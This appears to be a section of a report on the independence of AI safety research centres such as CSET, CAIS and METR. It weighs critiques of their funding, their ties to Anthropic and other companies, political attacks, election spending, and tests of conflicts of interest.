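In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that AI safety researchers form a community whose recruitment and research sustain each other. They examine four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They trace its founding ideas to effective altruism, the study of human extinction, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

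If the critics are right, the field could be biased even if no one interfered with any study. A student might read about AI risk on a forum, take career advice from a related charity, win a prize and then apply for a grant. People who already find the problem urgent run each stage, and newcomers who don't are likely to leave. CAIS's SafeBench competition worked this way on a small scale. It drew nearly 100 entries on topics CAIS had chosen, and no category was specifically about discrimination or surveillance.

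Donors' preferences may also have narrowed the field politically. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion started by Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser (username lukeprog), a commenter said that Good Ventures seemed to have very little interest in funding right-of-centre organisations. If so, conservatives had fewer chances to build their own centres.

The usual reply is that people who take the same funder's money disagree in public. Open Philanthropy gave CAIS $12.5 million, yet CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, has attacked ideas close to effective altruism. His *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warned that utilitarians at AI companies, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs. But Open Philanthropy had made its last grant to CAIS three years earlier, so he was not putting a renewal at risk.

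The news site Transformer is a better example, because Coefficient Giving is still its main funder, according to its *Editorial standards and ethics*. Transformer has criticised Public First Action, a campaign group on its own side of the debate, for keeping its donors secret.

These arguments are mostly about tactics and remedies, between people who already take catastrophic risk seriously. Ahmed and colleagues object to the field's choice of questions, so a range of answers to the same question does not refute their criticism. CSET showed stronger evidence of openness when it invited Sayash Kapoor, a prominent sceptic, to its workshop on automated research.

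The study doesn't show that the field's findings are wrong. Researchers in many subjects share training, funders and assumptions. A shared outlook does little damage where outsiders can repeat the work, as they have with METR's time horizons. It is more worrying for judgements such as the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can check by repeating the analysis.

### Whether the work helps AI companies

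Researchers at the AI Now Institute argue that donors' and governments' interest in existential risk drew officials closer to the technology industry. They write that most safety efforts have been voluntary and led by companies, and that firms such as Scale AI helped to set testing standards for the British and American institutes. Part of the reason is that officials need a developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model, whereas they can investigate biased hiring software by questioning employers and rejected applicants.

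Critics made a related complaint about CAIS's 2023 statement on extinction. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* said the statement overlooked problems including exploited workers, stolen data and the resources that AI consumes. The Independent's *The real reason companies are warning* argued that the statement helped the companies that signed it by making the risks seem natural and inevitable, when those companies were choosing to build the technology and profit from it. Some critics also object to using the word "safety" only for extinction, since a wrongful arrest caused by faulty software is a safety problem for the person arrested.

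A newer version of the complaint comes from the other side of politics. Hallas (2026) reported in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* that critics warn the safety campaign aims to sideline American companies that favour more open models. Strict rules could well have that effect, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, but this does not show that researchers propose the rules for that reason. In 2025 CSET's CyberAI team published work on how open-weight models can spur research and innovation.

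Companies have often acted as though the centres' proposals would hurt them. NVIDIA fought the chip controls, and OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, the California bill that CAIS's lobbying arm co-sponsored. But the bills that passed were mainly disclosure laws, which the largest developers could accept. AI Now's argument therefore describes the results better than it describes the researchers' aims. CAIS has since, in effect, answered The Independent's objection by organising a statement that blames a named company for what it chooses to build.

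CSET is a useful test of whether company money changes findings, because it analyses chip controls and takes gifts from technology companies. NVIDIA gave it less than $15,000 in 2025, at most about 0.1% of the centre's average yearly funding in its early years. There is little sign that the gift softened CSET's position on chip exports. CSET says its 2025 study of Chinese military contracts informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China, and it plans to publish technical data on more than 2,000 advanced semiconductors.

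Google.org gave CSET at least $1 million, so Google is a more important case. Rules for AI developers are a better test of its influence than chip exports, since Google does not depend on selling chips to China as NVIDIA once did. Toner called for more transparency and for whistleblower protection in her 2025 testimony to Congress, and both would affect Google.

This is good evidence that CSET still criticises industries that give it money. It does not show which studies CSET decided not to start, and a centre hoping for another large gift might avoid an awkward subject without being asked. The annual report does not give the purpose of the Google.org gift. Publishing the purpose would help readers judge where to look for bias.

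### Ties to Anthropic

On 17 September 2026 the Washington Examiner published an investigation, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), which reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that publicise AI's possible harms. One target of this criticism is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays the salaries of fellows in newsrooms and publishes Transformer.

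"Anthropic allies" is a fair description of some of Tarbell's donors, but not all of them. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as donors, and the main backers of both invested in Anthropic. But it also lists the Future of Life Institute, whose chair, Max Tegmark, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*.

Tarbell had already answered similar criticism. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* quoted Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, who said that fellows and newsrooms had complete autonomy. The centre also says it does not choose fellows for their ideology. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reported Crosson's claim of a "strict firewall" between funding and journalism, and Tarbell's accusation that OpenAI was trying to discredit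 the centre.

A firewall can stop a donor from changing a story, but donors still pay for more reporting on AI than newsrooms would fund themselves, which is the purpose of the programme. Disclosure to readers is the best remedy, and NBC did tell its audience that the Future of Life Institute partly funded Tarbell.

In a post on X, Bass (2026) argued that the evaluator METR belongs to an "Anthropic Network" that cannot afford to harm Anthropic. By his figures, Good Ventures' Anthropic shares rose in value from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later.

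If those figures are right, the conflict of interest is large. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. That would be $25 million on assets of $500 million, and $385 million on assets of $7.7 billion. The larger sum is 28 times METR's revenue in 2024. Moskovitz cannot take back shares that a charitable foundation owns, so he does not gain personally when their value rises, but the organisations that hope for the foundation's grants might.

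Bass is wrong to conclude that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". METR takes no money from AI companies, and the growth of a foundation's assets does not show how much of METR's income depends on that foundation. METR also published a critical review of Anthropic's risk report on 20 October, a month before the company's shares began trading. An evaluator protecting the share price would have chosen milder words.

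Personal ties may threaten the centres' independence more than funding does. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest after living with or dating someone at the audited company. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, but disclosure doesn't remove them. METR could reduce the problem by keeping staff with close personal ties to a company off the team that assesses it.

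Hendrycks has made a different claim about Anthropic's influence. He says some groups privately backed the statement against the company but feared losing funding if they did so publicly. He did not name them, so outsiders cannot verify this. A list of the groups that did not sign would prove little, because many people who worry about Anthropic may have disliked the wording or doubted that it was fair to single out one company. Hendrycks also has a reason to favour an explanation that makes his coalition look larger than it is.

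The claim is still plausible, given the size of Good Ventures' reported holding. Later grant records may help to test it. The claim would become much more credible if funders with Anthropic shares stopped supporting groups that signed while treating similar non-signatories well. Those funders could also promise publicly not to penalise grantees for criticising the company.

### The attacks from Washington

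*Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks accused the company of pursuing "regulatory capture", or trying to shape rules for its own benefit. The following month, he blamed public distrust of AI on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist donors (Fortune, 2025). He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium and traces much of their money to a small group of donors.

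In September 2026 the Pentagon joined the criticism when one of its accounts posted "Americanism, not effective altruism." *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) collected similar remarks from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, who called the movement's ideology "dangerous". The Pentagon was hardly neutral, since it was fighting Anthropic in court over safeguards on the military use of Anthropic's models.

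The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) added that outside evaluators resemble what the foundation calls the "censorship industry" of the social media era. Its main example of someone who moved from one field to the other is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 he suggested ways for Facebook to restrict Donald Trump's posts, such as delaying them for a week, and he later advised an OpenAI programme on public participation in AI rules.

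The Bull Moose Project said in a report that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the New York Post's use of the report deceptive. Coefficient Giving spends heavily on global health and other causes unrelated to AI. The Post itself put the sum for candidates, undisclosed political groups and AI safety organisations at $611 million, about a tenth of the total.

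| Accusation | Part that is well supported | Part that is not |
|---|---|---|
| A "Doomer Industrial Complex" manufactured distrust of AI | A few donors fund many of the groups | The public would trust AI without them |
| AI "doomers" have spent $5.9 billion | A large donor network exists | Most of the money went on AI |
| Effective altruism is a left-wing movement | In a 2024 survey, 70% of its members leaned left | Their technical findings are partisan |
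| METR is close to a government-funded body | It works with RAND, which relies heavily on federal money | RAND or the government controls its findings |
| Evaluators are a new censorship network | Some people have moved from studying disinformation to AI | METR decides what models may say |

The talk of censorship raises a serious question about who decides which requests models should refuse. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and benchmarks such as HarmBench measure how well those refusals hold up. Whoever writes the list of harmful requests therefore has some influence over what millions of people can ask. Publishing the list, as CAIS did, lets others challenge it. The criticism applies less to METR, whose best-known work, on time horizons, has little to do with political speech.

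Supporters of the centres can exaggerate too. Tech Policy Press published a claim that AI safety receives less funding in a year than one frontier company spends in a day. The comparison is useful for illustrating how small the field is beside the industry, but the field's size doesn't rule out bias.

Polls suggest that public concern about AI extends beyond effective altruists. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and writes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign. Fortune (2026) reports that Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup each found a turning point in public opposition around February 2026, well before the Pentagon's posts. Some of that opposition was to data centres.

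The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that safety groups were funding content creators, so some of the alarm people see online is paid for. It also described a bipartisan declaration endorsed by figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader, and noted that these allies do not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. People can distrust AI companies without expecting extinction. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reported that Gary Marcus signed the statement against Anthropic but said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone.

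A poll cannot show where people got their opinions, and "moderate risk" means different things to different respondents. Even so, a few donors are unlikely to have caused a worry that most of the country shares.

### When allied groups spend on elections

By October 2026 Axios was reporting a flood of AI safety money into political races. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a campaign to win over Republicans, which Public First Action announced in July, when it had already raised more than $80 million. The project cost more than GovAI spent on all its work in 2025.

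AI companies and their leaders are on both sides of the debate over AI safety regulation. Gizmodo's *There’s an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C* lists the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes most AI safety regulation. Pigman's *AI’s bitter rivalry heads to Washington* reports that Anthropic made a major donation to a rival group. Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports safeguards.

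This spending can harm researchers who had no part in it. Few legislators can check how a centre estimated training compute or sorted Chinese contracts, so they rely partly on its reputation. A legislator who has just survived a campaign of hostile advertisements may not want a briefing from a centre funded by the same donors. Opponents can also dismiss an inconvenient study as campaign material instead of answering it. If the candidates those donors supported win, the centre may get better access, but it then has a reason to criticise them less.

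Campaigners reply that safety groups cannot leave elections to Leading the Future. A legislator who votes for safeguards and then faces its advertisements alone may not vote for them again. That is a good argument for spending the money, but the spending still harms research. Supporting both parties helps a little, though a Republican may still see a $15 million project as an attempt to buy conservative support.

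The risk of being confused with a campaign group is greater for CAIS than for CSET, which belongs to a university and has no lobbying arm. CAIS shares its name with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and a busy congressional aide is unlikely to remember which of the two wrote a benchmark and which is lobbying for a bill. The distinction between the fund and Public First Action is even easier to miss. A research centre can protect itself by stating which campaign groups it has no connection with, barring staff from also working for such groups, and publishing its data before anyone uses the findings in an advertisement.

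### Four tests of independence

Any centre can easily claim to be independent. CSET says it was formed to be "independent of government, funder or ideological perspectives", and almost any centre would say the same. Donor disclosure, publication rights, overlapping boards and findings that hurt a funder are easier to check than such claims.

| Test | CSET | CAIS |
|---|---|---|
| Does it disclose its donors? | Names them in bands, without exact amounts or purposes | Much of its recent income has no publicly known source |
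| Can a funder block publication? | It says funders must respect its independence | No known veto, but it shares some projects with a company |
| Has it published findings that hurt a funder? | Yes, on chip exports | Yes, through its support for regulation |
| Do its leaders hold posts at companies it studies? | Toner once sat on OpenAI's board | Hendrycks advised xAI and Scale AI until November 2026 |

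CSET is more open about its donors than CAIS. Readers can see that NVIDIA is among them and take that into account when judging CSET's work on chips. The largest known grant to CAIS in 2024 came through a fund that does not reveal the original donor. CAIS could fix this by naming everyone who gives more than, say, $100,000, and by refusing large gifts from donors who insist on anonymity.

Contracts determine what a centre may publish, so their wording is more informative than a general assurance. METR disclosed the terms of its November assessment of Anthropic, including the company's right to make cuts to the report. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic refused to give the full report even to a committee of the British House of Commons. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter to the committee's chair that the cuts make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". CSET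 and CAIS rely less on private access and so have less need to accept such terms, but they could still publish the relevant clauses of their largest grants and joint projects.

Findings that hurt a funder are the most persuasive evidence of independence when the funder is large and still paying. CSET's work on chip exports is only weak evidence, since NVIDIA's gift was so small. In 2024, the year CAIS received a grant from OpenAI's nonprofit, CAIS's lobbying arm was sponsoring a bill that OpenAI opposed. That is stronger evidence, though the grant was only about 3% of CAIS's revenue. CAIS's campaign against Anthropic is weaker evidence, because Anthropic is a competitor of OpenAI and not a known donor to CAIS.

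Some people hold posts both at AI companies and at the centres or their funders, and such overlaps are common. Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant that launched CSET, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Matheny was a trustee of the body that elects some of Anthropic's directors until December 2023, when he left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Such posts let researchers see how companies make decisions, but also give them loyalties to those companies and secrets to keep.

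Toner's case shows that a board member can still criticise the company. In October 2023 she co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, a CSET paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's. The New York Times reported that Sam Altman complained to her about it. Weeks later she and other directors dismissed him, and she left the board after he returned. The paper is evidence of independence from OpenAI, but readers also had to wonder whether a dispute inside the company had influenced it.

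Hendrycks's advisory posts raise a similar doubt. CAIS produced Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index with Scale AI while he was advising the company. His token salary removed most of the financial motive, but Scale AI gained prestige from both benchmarks. CSET's new advisory board deserves the same scrutiny. The centre's annual report names the board's members but not their business interests. Both centres could publish a register of their leaders' and advisers' outside posts, with dates, and state who stepped aside from which project.
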